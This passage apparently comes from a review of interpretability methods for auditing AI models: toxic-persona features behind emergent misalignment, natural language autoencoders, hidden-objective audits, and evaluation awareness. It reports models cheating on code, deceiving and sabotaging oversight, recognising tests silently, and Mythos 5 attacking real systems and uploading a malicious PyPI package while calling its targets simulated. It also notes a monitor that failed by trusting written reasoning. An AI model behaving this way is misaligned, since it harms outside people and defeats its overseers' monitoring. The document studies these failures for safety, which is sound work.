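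The rise at 5% is hard to interpret. The model may have misbehaved too rarely for 44 prompts to reveal it, or the feature may have become slightly more active without any misbehaviour. A second result is more convincing. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored 0% on the same test, but other tests found that such training increased deception and sabotage of oversight, so in this case the higher activity accompanied misbehaviour that the first test had missed.

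The feature's activity also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. This is partly a result of the method, since the researchers had ranked the features by how much they rose in nine of the misaligned models. An alarm for real use would also need a threshold and an estimate of how often harmless fine-tuning pushes the feature's activity above it.

Wang and colleagues admit that theirs was an easy audit. They already knew about the misconduct, could produce it on demand, and only had to compare models before and after brief training. They also tried ranking the features without the 44 prompts, using activity on the fine-tuning data alone. The toxic persona and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100. But the team had relied on known misconduct when steering to identify the important features, and they don't know how that step would work without it.

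Other groups have reproduced the phenomenon. Turner and others found it in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, and a 14-billion-parameter model gave 40% misaligned answers while remaining 99% coherent. These results support the behavioural finding more than the feature-based explanation, because a feature from GPT-4o's autoencoder has no exact counterpart in another model. Some features don't reappear even when researchers retrain an autoencoder on the same model, so the obvious check is to train several autoencoders on GPT-4o and repeat the search with each.

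The insecure-code model's broad misalignment was surprisingly easy to remove. After training on 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training it instead on 120 examples of correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%, but the model was still more likely to write insecure code, so some of what had caused the misalignment evidently remained.

### Turning activity into text

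Sparse autoencoders produce thousands of features that researchers then have to label. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a tool meant to avoid this labelling by describing a model's internal activity directly in words.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain how it works. The tool consists of two adapted copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a short text about it. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to recover the activation, producing ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making ‖h − ĥ‖² small. The researchers measure success as

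1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation and E means the average over many activations. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing h̄, and 1 is perfect. Their tools reach 0.6 to 0.8.

This training doesn't require the text to be true. The verbaliser first learns to imitate summaries of written passages, and some of its later claims about a prompt are plainly false. For instance, if a prompt mentions a dynasty, the text may name a king who isn't in the prompt. The researchers therefore pay more attention to themes that recur over neighbouring tokens than to details.

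Researchers can also test a description by editing it. For the couplet about the carrot, the description for Claude Opus 4.6 at the line break mentioned a rabbit. Researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the outputs. This worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes. So the description picked out something that influences the next line, though some of the new lines were odd.

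The most convincing use came from the audit of Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the prompt mentioned vodka, which seemed a likely trigger, but the descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the investigators replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The descriptions suggested that the model persistently represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the investigators to the training data, where they found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with untranslated responses.

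This evidence is strong because the training data could easily have contained no faulty pairs. It would be stronger if a model retrained without those pairs stopped switching languages.

### Looking for a planted objective

In 2025, Marks and others created a model with a hidden objective so that auditors could look for it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate this model. Agents with natural language autoencoders were better than the baseline agents at finding the root cause of its misalignment.

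Unlike in earlier work, these agents could succeed without the training data that had produced the objective. An auditor who has that data can search it for whatever taught the model its objective, and may not need to look inside the network. If an objective arose by accident, the data might contain no such evidence.

But success on this model doesn't show how often an auditor would report a hidden objective in a model that has none. The descriptions are sometimes false, and an agent that expects to find misalignment could take a false one as confirmation. A good benchmark should therefore also include models without hidden objectives.

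### Whether a model recognises a test

A model that can recognise a test may behave well only during tests, and it may hide that it has recognised one or simply not mention it.

The audit of Opus 4.6 found descriptions of the model suspecting a test in cases where its output didn't mention one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent record of the model's beliefs to compare with these descriptions. They checked whether mentions of testing in the descriptions varied as expected. These mentions were more common for evaluation transcripts than for real conversations, and less common after the researchers rewrote the evaluations to be more realistic.

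These comparisons show that the tool responds to something related to testing. But artificial prompts also have artificial wording, and the model's activity will carry information about that wording whether or not the model uses it to conclude anything. Probes have the same problem, but it is harder to notice here because the tool's output is fluent English.

To find out whether recognition affects behaviour, an experimenter has to change it. Steering can do this, as in Anthropic's earlier work on a Claude Sonnet model. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 2% of obvious tests and 8% of realistic ones, and that steering it away from recognising tests raises the first figure to 8%. If the same steering leaves the second figure at 8%, recognition probably explains the difference. If it raises both figures by six points, the steering may just be making the model less careful. (These numbers are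 invented.)

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, in July 2026. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models behaved better in later experiments. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement was due to better training or to the models' awareness of being evaluated. Both explanations predict good behaviour in a test, so more tests of the same kind won't show which is correct.

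Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replicated the incident in simulations and found that Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by reasoning that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating such misconduct as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

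### What Mythos 5 took to be real

Anthropic considered the same excuse in a separate set of incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a faulty configuration had left it open. In July 2026, the company said that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It had based that explanation on what the models wrote in their reasoning, and withdrew it in September.

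In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site people use to install most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model's reasoning clearly treated only about 1% of the evidence it met as a sign of the real internet. When investigators showed the same evidence piece by piece to separate copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of it to be real.

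The investigators looked for doubts that the model hadn't written down, using a natural language autoencoder and the template lens, which measures how much an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. In sentences where the environment was described as simulated, the lens detected words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in matched text. The autoencoder's output included a reference to something as real in 44 of the 234 actions where the model referred to a simulation.

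Anthropic describes these results as inconclusive alone but weakly suggestive, and even "weakly suggestive" may overstate them. In one example, the model wrote that it was at a simulated checkout for the payment company Stripe, while the verbaliser's description was that a real Stripe page had loaded. The page was in fact real, so the model's activity would carry the details of a real page whether or not the model believed it was one. The verbaliser, which is itself a language model, could then have supplied the word "real". The figure of 44 in 234 would be more informative if we knew how often the verbaliser produces the word "real" when a model is working in an actual simulation.

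The tool also described some of the model's answers to later questions as rationalisations, but only 103 of 2,430. Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the descriptions may just reflect that text.

A second model, which Anthropic used for internal research, provided a comparison. The tool found signs of rationalisation in 10 of 210 answers in which this model said it wouldn't attack a real target but carried on with its task. It found no reliable signs in answers where the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped. At a rate of about 5%, though, an investigator would need some 60 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. In the main test, the model stopped in only 15 of the 225 answers in which it said it wouldn't attack a real target.

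The more informative experiments changed the transcript and let the model continue from there. The investigators added signs that the internet was real at the point just before Mythos 5 committed to the malicious package. The model acknowledged that the internet might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but still acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time. It gave up its original route to PyPI only when the output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet. Its stated view of the situation therefore had surprisingly little influence on what it did.

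Similar experiments on another model, Claude Opus 4.7, found a clearer cause. The model identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as permitted by the exercise. Further evidence that the company was real hardly changed how often the model acted against it (69% before and 67% after). A notice that access was forbidden reduced the rate to 23%, and a firmer note from the user reduced it to zero. These results showed, without internal evidence, that permission affected the model's behaviour much more than whether the company was real.

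### Features and simpler monitors

Learned features have a mixed record against simpler methods. Google DeepMind's learned features did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent, but OpenAI researchers made faster progress on emergent misalignment with sparse autoencoders than with simpler methods based on directions.

These results are compatible because the tasks differ. Someone with examples of harmful requests can train a probe on them directly, and first describing the activity in terms of features may lose useful information. The OpenAI researchers didn't know in advance what had changed in their model, and a dictionary of features gave them a list of candidates. Having found the toxic persona feature, they could train an ordinary probe to detect the same change, and it might well do better than the feature.

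Anthropic's probes for hacking flagged more than 40% of the actions in each of the three incidents the company studied closely. The probes would have stopped the attacks, but Anthropic doesn't use them in cybersecurity exercises because they also flag legitimate work there. A probe that detects hacking can't distinguish an authorised attack from an unauthorised one, which was the distinction that mattered with Opus 4.7.

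### When agreement adds confidence

The cases differ most in what the investigators changed:

| Claim | Levels examined | Intervention | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A toxic persona feature drives emergent misalignment in GPT-4o | Features of one layer; whole model | Steering in both directions | No circuit; steering not matched to the natural rise |
| Opus 4.6 switched language because it misjudged the user's first language | Activity of one layer; whole model; also training data | Changes to the prompt | No retraining without the faulty data |
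| Agents can find a planted objective | Activity; whole model | The objective itself was planted | No innocent models; natural goals may differ |
| Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised a test without saying so | Activity of one layer | More realistic prompts | No independent record of what it recognised |
| Mythos 5 had unstated doubts about the simulation | Activity; whole model | Changes to the transcript | No change to the activity said to carry the doubts |
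| Opus 4.7 attacked because it assumed it had permission | Whole model only | Changes to the transcript | No account of the mechanism |

In the first two cases, agreement raised confidence. The rise in the toxic persona feature could have been a harmless side effect of fine-tuning, and steering alone could have worked by an unnatural route. Each result makes the alternative explanation of the other less likely. With the language switching, the faulty training data was evidence from outside the network, so a mistake by the verbaliser couldn't have produced it.

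Agreement between two methods adds much less evidence when both can go wrong for the same reason. Suppose each of two tools reports doubt 80% of the time when a model has doubts and 20% of the time when it has none. One report of doubt multiplies the odds that the model has doubts by four, and two independent reports multiply them by 16. But if both tools respond to the same misleading detail in the prompt, and so always agree, the second report adds nothing.

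The two tools used on Mythos 5 are probably somewhere in between. They work differently, but both read the model's activity on the same text. Neither shows what the model does with the information in that activity. The behavioural evidence has its own problems, because language models graded much of it.

Anthropic's July explanation and one of its monitors failed together. Both relied on the models' written reasoning. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. When the investigators removed the reasoning and ran the monitor again, it flagged about 50%.

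Anthropic's researchers also disagreed at times about what it means for a model to hold a belief. They could avoid some of that difficulty by testing a narrower claim, that Mythos 5 has an internal state which stops the attack when it is present. The line stating that the host was on the public internet stopped the original attack, so they could record the model's activity after that line and patch it into the original run. If the attack stopped there too, the patched activity would contain that state. They could then apply the autoencoder to the original run without the patch. If its descriptions already included "real", they must have been reflecting something other than the state that stops the attack.
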